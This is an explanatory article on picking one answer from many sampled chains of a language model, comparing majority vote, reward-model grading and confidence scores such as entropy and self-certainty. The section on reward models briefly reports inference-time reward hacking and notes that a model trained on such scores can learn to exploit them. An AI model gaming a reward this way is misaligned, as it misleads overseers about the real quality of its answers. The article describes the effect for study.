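# Choosing among a language model's sampled answers by entropy and confidence

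## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. Each piece involves a random draw, so the same model can answer the same question differently on every run. On tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics exercises or programming, some runs succeed and others fail. Sampling many answers and keeping one can therefore improve accuracy without changing the model. The gain depends on the rule for choosing. The simplest rule counts how often each answer occurs. Another rule, which takes more computation, uses a second model to grade every answer. A growing body of work, most of it from 2025 and 2026, tries to avoid the second model by using probabilities that the answering model already computes as it writes.

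### From tokens to chains

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) explain in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary at each position. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. A sampling program draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response. A chain is one complete response, including both the written reasoning and the final answer.

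Temperature controls how often the draws depart from the likeliest token. The sampling program divides every logit ℓ by the temperature T before the softmax, so that token j receives the probability

p(j) = exp(ℓⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches 0, the sampler picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding, and repeated runs return the same chain. Sampling many different chains therefore requires a positive temperature. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used T = 0 when their model generated one answer and T = 0.7 when it generated a hundred, because these values worked best in their trials. Many samplers also discard unlikely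 tokens, for example by keeping only the 40 most likely.

Small differences between runs grow because the distribution for each later token depends on the tokens already drawn. In an example from Kang and colleagues, one chain factors a quadratic equation while another applies the quadratic formula. The factoring chain makes a mistake in its first step, so its answer is wrong even though the arithmetic that follows is correct.

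### Coverage and the selection gap

Pass@1 is the average accuracy of one sampled chain. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of questions on which at least one of N chains is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 88% for p = 0.1 and N = 20. In practice, researchers draw a large pool of N chains once for each question and count the c correct ones. The chance that a random subset of k chains contains at least one correct chain is then 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. They average this chance over the questions to estimate pass@k.

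Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 chains per question in *Large Language Monkeys*. One of their tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on 128 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct chain, rose from 82.9% with 100 chains to 98.44% with 10,000. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports that single chains in the same logs were right 27% of the time. If all the questions had been equally hard, ten chains would have covered 96% of them. Coverage rose more slowly because the model solves some questions only once in hundreds or thousands of tries.

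High coverage helps a user directly only when something can check the answers. Brown and colleagues had unit tests for the software issues in SWE-bench Lite, and 250 attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct raised the share of solved issues from 15.9% to 56%. On MATH, they had to choose without the answer key, and the selection rule that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy as the number of sampled chains grew from 100 to 10,000.

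The selection gap is the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers, which *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) writes as pass@K minus the accuracy of the selection rule. Bay and Yearick measured it for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, with 256 chains per question. Pass@1 was about 27%, the most frequent answer was correct on 45% of questions, and coverage was 88%, so the gap was 43 points. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) instead divides the selection rule's gain over pass@1 by the gain that perfect selection would bring. Here that share is 18 points out of 61, or about 30%.

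Coverage can overstate a model's ability because it also counts lucky guesses. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right option 99% of the time, but nothing about the guesses would help a selection rule identify it. The problem seems smaller for questions with open numerical answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the reference answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of the chains, which would have given a good selector something to detect.

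### Majority vote

The majority vote returns the most frequent final answer among the chains, even if fewer than half of them give it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. With Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a vote among 40 chains reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for greedy decoding. They attribute the gain to different sound lines of reasoning leading to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. Bay and Yearick's measurements fit this explanation. On MATH-500, their small Llama model gave the correct answer in more than half of its chains for only 20% of the questions. The vote was still right on 45%, because the errors on the other questions it got right were spread across different answers.

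Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, could compare answers as exact strings because every GSM8K answer is an integer. Two correct programs may not share a single line, so Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, treat agreement as ill-defined for code. Essays and letters raise the same difficulty. Even when answers can be matched, voting gives a well-argued chain of reasoning no more weight than a muddled one that reaches the same result.

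Voting also fails when the most common answer is wrong. As the number of chains grows, the observed frequencies approach the model's underlying answer distribution, and the vote settles on the most probable answer. Bay and Yearick conclude that when this answer is wrong but the correct one has positive probability, the accuracy of the vote on that question tends to 0 while coverage tends to 1. In their MATH-500 data, the vote had levelled off by about 64 chains.

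How often this happens depends on the model and the questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models on hard science questions, a vote among 64 chains was less accurate than a single chain on most problems. This may happen more often with models that reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off, across five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. Agreement is then weaker evidence of correctness, because voting relies on wrong answers differing from one another.

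In such cases, only a minority of the chains reach the correct answer, so a selector has to overrule the majority vote to return it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes "rescues", which replace a wrong answer with a correct one, from "regressions", which replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A selector beats the vote only if its rescues outnumber its regressions. On questions where the vote is usually right, it has few opportunities for rescues and many for regressions.

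### Best-of-N and trained reward models

Best-of-N scores each of the N chains and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't need answers to match, so it works for programs as well as numbers. A weighted vote combines voting and scoring by counting each chain's vote for its final answer in proportion to the chain's score. The results of both methods depend on where the scores come from. The established source is a reward model, a separate model trained to grade answers.

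An outcome reward model takes a question and a finished response and returns one number, normally the estimated probability that the response is correct. Cobbe and colleagues built an early one, which they called a verifier. They sampled 100 chains for every training question, labeled each chain by comparing its final answer with the answer key, and trained the verifier on the labeled chains. Training reduces −log f on correct chains and −log(1 − f) on incorrect ones, where f is the predicted probability of correctness. This labeling doesn't require a person to read the chains, but it counts a chain as correct even if it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

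A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead. To train theirs, Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in a chain, then labelled every step before it "correct" and the rest "incorrect". Best-of-N needs one number per chain, so the step scores have to be combined. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied them to estimate the probability that every step is right. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the lowest step score and found that how the scores were combined made little difference.

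Both types also exist in a generative form, in which the grader writes out a check of the chain and then gives a verdict. Its score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the verdict, averaged over several written checks.

Step-by-step grading assumes that a chain never recovers from an error, but some chains do. Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, a test set with human-labeled steps, contained a wrong step and still ended in the correct answer. Process reward models judged these chains particularly badly.

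### Why researchers want a substitute

The first difficulty with process reward models is collecting labels for individual steps. Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 human step labels covering 75,000 solutions. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human labellers with a larger language model. The researchers manually checked chains from 30 questions and estimated that about 75% of the chains had correct labels. The automatic labels also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from it, the model's agreement with them on chains it had originally passed as correct fell from 83% to 7%. Outcome labels are far easier to collect, but only where an answer key exists.

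The second objection to reward models is the computation they require. Kang and colleagues point out that a reward model often needs about as many parameters as the model it grades. Running time, however, varies widely between graders. In the tests of Lee and colleagues, a grader that reads the chain once and outputs a number took 0.0005 seconds per chain, while a generative outcome grader took 0.0571 seconds, over a hundred times as long. Running time is therefore a problem mainly for generative graders.

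Reward models also transfer poorly to new kinds of task. Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 reasoning chains per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of college subjects, and weighted the votes with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model trained on mathematics. The weighted vote beat the plain majority vote by 4.80 percentage points in mathematics, but by only 0.35 in law, 0.34 in philosophy and 0.20 in history. Training the reward model on many subjects fixed much of this weakness, but required a new set of labelled chains.

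The last problem gets worse as more chains are sampled. Reward models make errors, and best-of-N picks the chain with the highest score, so a larger sample makes it more likely that the winner is one the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the effect as a fall in true quality while the score keeps rising, once selection passes a certain threshold. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that performance with their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved up to 400 chains and then declined. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed a steeper fall with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 chains. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Their reward model was small and general-purpose, so these figures show how bad the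 effect can get and may not apply to a strong mathematical grader. Subtracting a penalty for atypical chains raised GSM8K accuracy at 512 chains to 81.1%.

In all these cases the answering model does not change, and the search alone finds the errors. If developers then train the model on such scores, the model can also learn to produce chains that exploit them.

### Using the model's own probabilities

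A confidence score is a single number that rates a chain using the model's own probabilities or its own judgement of the chain. The model computes the probabilities as it generates the chain, so a score based on them needs no labels or second model, and it works for code as well as for numbers. Choosing the chain with the highest score still tends to select overrated chains, as it does with any imperfect score.

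In this invented example, eight chains answer the same question, and each has a confidence score, with higher numbers meaning more confidence. The correct answer is B.

| Final answer | Number of chains | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 11, 10, 9, 8 |
| B (correct) | 3 | 15, 14, 13 |
| C | 1 | 16 |

The majority vote uses only the middle column and returns A, which has four chains against three and one for the other two answers. It therefore misses the correct answer, which was also among the samples. The last column holds information that the vote does not use, and the model produced it with almost no extra computation. The experiments with confidence scores test whether such information can close the selection gap as well as a trained scorer does.

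## How a model's confidence is measured

Most confidence scores are computed from the model's next-token distributions in two steps. One formula reduces the distribution at each position to a number, and another combines these numbers over the whole chain into a single score. Kang and colleagues compared several formulas for the first step and used a plain average for the second. Other methods ask the model to judge its finished answer, or measure how closely several sampled answers agree in meaning.

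### Measures for a single position

In the formulas below, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p(j) is the probability of token j at one position, and log is the natural logarithm.

The simplest measure is log p(y), the log-probability of the token y that the sampler drew. It is 0 if the model gave y a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as the probability falls. It partly reflects luck, because the sampler sometimes draws an unlikely token even when another is much more likely. If four possible tokens have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the drawn token scores −0.03 about 97% of the time and −4.6 otherwise.

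Token entropy removes this luck by averaging over every token the sampler could have drawn:

H = −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j).

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all tokens are equally likely. In the four-token case it is about 0.17. A confidence score uses −H, so that a higher number means more confidence. Kang and colleagues also tried −exp(H). The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, which is 1.18 in the four-token case.

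Gini concentration is Σⱼ p(j)², the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It runs from 1/V to 1. Squaring makes small probabilities almost irrelevant. In the four-token case, the three unlikely tokens contribute only 0.0003 of the 0.94 total.

A distribution can also get its score from its distance to the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the probability 1/V. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It gives different results depending on which distribution comes first:

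KL(p‖U) = Σⱼ p(j) log(V p(j)) = log V − H

KL(U‖p) = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V p(j)).

KL(p‖U) equals negative entropy, −H, plus a constant, so the two rank positions identically. Self-certainty averages KL(U‖p), with the arguments reversed, over the chain.

Token confidence uses only the k most likely tokens. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define it as

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(j), summed over the k most likely tokens.

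The formula measures confidence despite its minus sign because the k probabilities add up to at most 1. When the top token takes nearly all the probability, the others become tiny and their negative logarithms become large. With k = 1 there are no other tokens, so the formula gives its lowest value when the model is surest. With k = V it equals KL(U‖p) plus log V. Fu and colleagues also use the name "self-certainty" for the average of C over a chain, but C leaves out every token below the top k, so this average can disagree with the self-certainty computed over the whole vocabulary.

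### Why the direction of the divergence matters

KL(p‖U) weights each token by its probability, so tokens that the model would almost never write hardly count. KL(U‖p) weights all tokens equally, so in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 20 most likely ones carry 0.02% of the weight, and the score depends almost entirely on how improbable the other tokens are.

Two distributions over four tokens show the effect. In p = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), one token has nearly all the probability and the other three share the rest equally. In q = (0.90, 0.0999, 0.00005, 0.00005), a second token has about a 10% chance and the other two have almost none.

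| Measure | p | q | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | −0.03 | −0.11 | p |
| Entropy (lower = more confident) | 0.17 | 0.33 | p |
| Gini concentration | 0.94 | 0.82 | p |
| KL(p‖U), or log V − entropy | 1.22 | 1.06 | p |
| KL(U‖p), used in self-certainty | 2.08 | 4.17 | q |
| Token confidence, k = 2 | 2.32 | 1.20 | p |
| Token confidence, k = 3 | 3.08 | 4.10 | q |

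Entropy and self-certainty rank the two distributions in opposite orders, and token confidence agrees with one or the other depending on k. If the model halved the probabilities of the two rarest tokens in q and gave the difference to the first token, entropy would fall by only 0.0005, while KL(U‖p) would rise by 0.35. The sampler would almost never draw either of the two rare tokens, before or after the change.

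In terms of logits, the raw numbers before the softmax, KL(U‖p) equals log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ) minus the average logit minus log V. When one token dominates, the first term is close to the largest logit, so self-certainty measures roughly how far the largest logit is above the average across the vocabulary. A single token with probability zero makes the score infinite, so a program has to compute it before the sampler discards unlikely tokens.

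The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the improbable tokens carry information about correctness. Kang and colleagues chose KL(U‖p) because it selected answers best in their experiments with many chains. They also tried replacing the uniform distribution with the token frequencies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced on MATH training questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of 64 chains per question, this change raised accuracy on MATH from 56.46% to 56.78% but lowered it on GSM8K from 88.55% to 86.35%. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that a reference distribution fitted to one set of questions may not suit another.

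### From positions to a whole chain

The log-probability of an exact chain is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sampled tokens. As a confidence score, this sum favors short chains, because no term is positive and so an extra token can't raise the total. Suppose one chain has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.10, and another has 300 tokens with an average of −0.05. The sums are −10 and −15, so the shorter chain scores higher even though the model was more confident per token in the longer one.

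Dividing by the number of tokens n removes this penalty. The average log-probability is (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ), and perplexity is the exponential of its negative. The two chains above have perplexities of 1.11 and 1.05, and the lower value means more confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses the nth root of the chain's probability, which is 1 divided by the perplexity. All three measures rank chains in the same order of confidence.

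Averaging can instead favor longer responses. Kang and colleagues plotted confidence against response length for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics questions released after the model, with 64 responses per question. Longer responses tended to score higher on every measure except self-certainty. On the Level 4 questions of MATH, low perplexity also favored responses with no usable answer. In many of these, the model repeated itself or rambled past the requested format. Repetition makes the next token easy to predict, so a repetitive response can get a very high confidence score. Self-certainty gave these responses lower scores.

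The difference in self-certainty between correct and incorrect chains can be small. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, a GSM8K question asks for the price of 16 glasses when every second glass costs 60% of the full $5. A correct chain adds eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 to get $64, and scores 17.81. Another chain applies the discount repeatedly, arrives at $12.50, and scores 17.13.

An average over the whole chain also hides where the model is uncertain. A 2,000-token chain with entropy 0.1 at 1,950 positions and 2.0 at the other 50 has the same average as a chain with entropy of about 0.15 at every position. For this reason, Fu and colleagues score short windows of the chain instead.

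### Asking the model about its answer

Token-level measures capture uncertainty about the next token, which isn't always uncertainty about the answer. A model that gives "so", "thus" and "therefore" a probability of one third each has an entropy of 1.10 nats at that position, even if it would reach the same answer after any of them. A more direct approach is to ask the model whether its answer is right.

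The P(True) method asks the model to judge its chain once the chain is complete, then takes the probability of a favorable verdict from the next-token distribution. If the permitted replies are "yes" and "no", the score is the probability of "yes", usually divided by the combined probability of both words. Taubenfeld and colleagues, who credit the method to 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, asked for 1 or 0 and took the probability of 1. This added little computation, because the request took about 20 tokens to read and one to answer, while the chain typically ran to hundreds of tokens and didn't have to be processed again.

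An even simpler measure is stated confidence, a number such as a percentage that the model writes and the program uses unchanged. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 100 after the chain was finished. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, instead asked for a number between 0 and 1 on the last line of the response. Stated confidence works with any model that follows instructions, but the ratings can be coarse. If a model rates all eight of its chains at 95, the ratings can't distinguish them, whereas P(True) still can if the probability of "yes" is 0.91 for one chain and 0.94 for another.

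With both methods, the model that made the mistake also grades it. A misunderstanding of the question can survive into the verdict.

### Comparing the meaning of several answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in what they claim. A program draws several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning, often by having a language model check whether each of two answers implies the other. It then computes entropy over the groups:

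H(meaning) = −Σ P(g) log P(g),

where P(g) is the share of answers in group g. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" fall into one group, so a difference in wording doesn't count as uncertainty. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which requires token probabilities. Wu and colleagues cite semantic entropy, as studied by Farquhar and colleagues in 2024, as an effective way to detect invented facts.

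In the earlier invented example of eight chains, the answers A, B and C have shares of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which give a semantic entropy of 0.97. Eight different answers would give 2.08, and full agreement would give 0. Because semantic entropy is a score for the whole question rather than for each chain, a high value can be a reason to distrust all eight chains or to draw more, but it can't be used to choose one. Choosing the largest group amounts to a majority vote over meanings.

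Grouping numerical answers is trivial, but grouping free-text answers can take a lot of computation. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 56 comparisons.

### What each estimate needs

| Estimate | Extra computation | Token probabilities needed | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, perplexity | Almost none | The sampled token at each position | A chain |
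| Entropy, Gini concentration, self-certainty | Almost none | All tokens at each position | A chain |
| Token confidence | Almost none | The k most likely tokens at each position | A chain |
| P(True) | A short prompt and one token per chain | The verdict token only | A chain |
| Stated confidence | A short prompt and a few tokens per chain | None | A chain |
| Semantic entropy, by counting | Several chains and comparisons between them | None | A question |

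Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of these probabilities. Commercial services decide which ones to return, and in late 2026 they give limited access to those from their most capable models.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, describes an option that returns the log-probabilities of each output token and up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove this option whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them with reasoning switched off, but this also removes the written reasoning that most chain scores average over. *Using GPT-6* covers no models later than GPT-6.1.

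Google has reduced access to log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports that requests for them had suddenly begun to fail on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that the option still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked whether its absence from the newer models was a bug. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities, by design. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but this one matches what both users saw.

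Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models with OpenAI's software through a compatibility layer. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the response field for them empty. The layer also returns only one chain per request and omits Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek does return the reasoning text, according to its *Thinking Mode*. That document doesn't list log-probabilities among the settings that don't work in thinking mode, but this doesn't guarantee that DeepSeek supplies them.

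Some scores can't be computed even when a service returns the probabilities of 20 alternative tokens. Suppose these tokens hold 99.9% of the probability in a vocabulary of 100,000. The missing tokens then add between 0.007 and 0.018 to the entropy, so it can be estimated well. Self-certainty depends mainly on the missing tokens, so the 20 visible ones are little help in estimating it. Token confidence can be computed from the visible tokens alone if k is at most 20. If a model returns no probabilities, a user can ask it to state its confidence, or repeat a yes-or-no question and count the answers. A hundred answers estimate a probability of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.04, but they cost a hundred times as much as one.

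### Calibration and discrimination

One way to judge a confidence score is by its calibration. A score is calibrated if its values match actual success rates, so that about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A perfectly calibrated score has an error of 0. Self-certainty and token confidence aren't probabilities, so they would first need to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

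Discrimination is the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of correct chains accepted against the share of incorrect chains accepted as the acceptance threshold falls through all the scores. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change it.

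Choosing among chains requires discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, within a single question, and calibration doesn't provide it. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a model makes two guesses at one question, one of them right, and assigns each a confidence of 1/2. At a second question it makes three guesses, one of them right, and assigns each 1/3. The model is perfectly calibrated, since half of its answers at 1/2 and a third of its answers at 1/3 are correct, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right guess from the wrong ones on either question.

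An AUROC computed over all questions together can hide the same failure. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. Its confidence is always 0.95 when the question is easy and always 0.05 when it is hard. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the pooled AUROC is 0.95, because most correct answers belong to easy questions and most wrong ones to hard questions. Within any one question, all the confidences are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5. These confidences are useful for deciding which questions to leave unanswered, but they can't help choose among chains for the same question.

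Taubenfeld and colleagues measure within-question discrimination. They pair every correct chain with every incorrect chain for the same question and count how often the correct one has the higher score. Questions whose chains are all correct or all incorrect produce no pairs, so they are left out. A question with 15 correct and 15 incorrect chains produces 225 pairs, while one with 29 correct and one incorrect produces 29, so evenly split questions carry the most weight.

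One study tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench-Hard, with 30 chains per question. After a standard adjustment for over- or underconfidence, a stated rating of 0 or 1 had the lowest average calibration error, 0.005, but also the worst within-question discrimination, 52.2%. P(True) had the best discrimination, 62.3%, and a calibration error of 0.030. Length-normalized probability had the highest calibration error, 0.090, but its discrimination of 59.0% was better than the 56.1% for ratings from 0 to 100. Discrimination for all four methods was closer to chance (50%) than to a perfect ranking (100%).

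Wu and colleagues also found that a poorly calibrated model can discriminate between its correct and incorrect answers about as well as a much better calibrated one. They asked models to state their confidence in their answers to BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style mathematics problems. GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct had almost the same AUROC, 0.706 and 0.715, but their calibration errors were 0.160 and 0.632. The small model solved 29% of the problems and was badly overconfident. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking solved 56%, but its AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance. These AUROCs pool answers to different problems, so they may overstate how well stated confidence would separate correct from incorrect chains for a single problem. Training can improve calibration considerably, but this doesn't necessarily improve selection.

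Good within-question discrimination doesn't ensure that the top-scoring chain is right. In the invented example of eight chains, the correct chain scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. But the top-scoring chain is the only one that answered C, so best-of-N would return that wrong answer.

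## Choosing the single most confident chain

The simplest way to use a confidence score is best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring chain. This rule ignores how many chains reach each answer, so it can return an answer that only one chain reached, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the invented example of eight chains, the rule returns the wrong answer C because the only chain that reached it has the highest score.

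### Why a correct chain might look more probable

A well-trained model should give a sound next step more probability than an unsound one, and these differences should add up over a whole chain. In *PiCSAR*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim to find the reasoning r and answer y with the highest joint probability p(r, y | x) for a question x. No program can search all possible chains, so they sample a few and keep the most probable one.

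The most probable chain doesn't always contain the most probable answer, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. Suppose 30 chains with a probability of 0.01 each lead to one answer, and a single chain with a probability of 0.05 leads to another. The single chain is the most probable, but the first answer is six times as probable as the second. A majority vote estimates the probability of each answer, while best-of-N compares only individual chains. Best-of-N therefore has an advantage only where few chains lead to the right answer and the model assigns them unusually high probability.

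The argument also assumes that mistakes are less probable than correct steps, which fails when the model has learned something false. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes repeated tests of GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It measures confidence by agreement among samples, not by token probability. On 28% of the distinct cases, the model was confidently wrong for every person who ran the test, and on 50% it was confidently wrong for at least one of them. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and the order of the options also affected the answers. Even so, many of the errors were stable, which means the model gave them high probability.

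A mistake also has to lower the score of the chain that contains it. Kang and colleagues argue that an early mistake reduces confidence in the later steps too. In their quadratic-equation example, one chain factors the equation incorrectly but makes no errors in the arithmetic that follows. Self-certainty was lower for that arithmetic than for the later steps of the correct chain, while perplexity was about the same for both. A single example doesn't establish how often mistakes lower confidence in later steps.

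Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence scores depend on the links between steps. They sampled ten chains per question from each of three models on five benchmarks, and selected chains by self-certainty, average log-probability or entropy. They then hid all earlier steps and recomputed each step's score as if the step came directly after the question. If the scores measured whether each step follows from the previous ones, this should have made selection much worse.

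Accuracy, averaged over the benchmarks and the three scores, fell from 51.77% to 49.98% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.02% to 29.70% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 32.35% to 32.11% for Phi-3.5-mini. The largest drop on a single benchmark was Llama's on MATH-500, from 46.20% to 39.40%. Shuffling the steps lowered the averages for Qwen and Llama by just under two points and raised Phi's by about two. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly track fluency, meaning how natural each sentence looks on its own.

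The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Kim and Kim put the average loss below 1%, but their own tables show larger losses for two of the three models. The losses are also hard to interpret without the accuracy of a randomly chosen chain. If choosing by the intact score is barely more accurate than choosing at random, masking can't lower accuracy much. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 95.60% to 95.40% with the masking, probably because almost any of its chains would have been correct.

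Kim and Kim also tried to remove the fluency component. They computed self-certainty with the question and the earlier steps hidden, then subtracted half of it from the normal score. They report a small average gain in the text, but in their table, selecting by the corrected score was slightly less accurate than selecting by plain self-certainty on all five benchmarks, for example 64.13% against 65.47% on MATH-500. Fluency may therefore carry some useful information about correctness.

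### Self-certainty with up to 64 chains

Kang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of confidence scores for best-of-N. They sampled 64 chains per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, at temperature 0.6, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. They then used six measures to pick one chain from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64: average log-probability, perplexity, entropy, the exponential of entropy, Gini concentration and self-certainty. Average log-probability and perplexity always pick the same chain, so the test compares five rankings. They removed every chain without a readable answer and averaged the results over five repetitions.

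The measures that use the whole next-token distribution generally beat perplexity with 16 or more chains. Self-certainty kept improving up to 64 chains, while the other measures levelled off or declined after 16.

The researchers then compared self-certainty with simpler rules on other benchmarks, using the same model. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of short Python programs. The "first readable" column gives the accuracy of the first chain with an extractable answer.

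| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | First readable | Self-certainty, 8 chains | Self-certainty, 64 chains | Majority vote, 8 chains | Majority vote, 64 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.00% | 82.08% | 87.32% | 88.90% | 89.42% | 90.99% |
| MATH | 47.96% | 49.09% | 54.63% | 56.70% | 58.60% | 63.40% |
| CRUXEval-O | 39.88% | 42.93% | 45.38% | 45.83% | 47.58% | 50.42% |

Selecting the chain with the highest self-certainty was more accurate than greedy decoding but less accurate than the majority vote on every benchmark. It also gained less from additional chains. Going from 8 to 64 chains on MATH raised its accuracy by 2.1 points and the majority vote's by 4.8.

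Part of the gain over greedy decoding comes from skipping chains with no readable answer, which greedy decoding can't do, and has nothing to do with confidence. Skipping these chains accounts for only about one of the nine points gained on MATH, but more than half of the gain on LiveBench-Math. Greedy decoding reached 12.23% there, the first readable chain 17.66%, and self-certainty with eight chains 20.87%. The majority vote reached 22.50%.

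The three methods ranked in the same order for a model trained to reason at length. With 64 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the Level 3 questions of MATH, the vote was right on 87.62%, the chain with the highest self-certainty on 84.08% and greedy decoding on 77.54%, in a single trial. Kang and colleagues attribute the weakness of best-of-N to samples with spuriously high scores. They therefore also used self-certainty to rank the chains in a weighted vote, known as Borda voting.

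### Why perplexity favors chains that never finish

Repetition can give an unfinished chain a lower perplexity than a finished one. Suppose a chain contains 300 tokens of reasoning with an average log-probability of −0.30, then repeats one sentence for 1,700 tokens with an average of −0.01. The average over the whole chain is −0.054, which gives a perplexity of 1.06. A chain that finishes the problem with an average of −0.20 has a perplexity of 1.22, so choosing the lowest perplexity selects the repetitive chain. The longer the repetition continues, the less the uncertain reasoning at the start affects the average.

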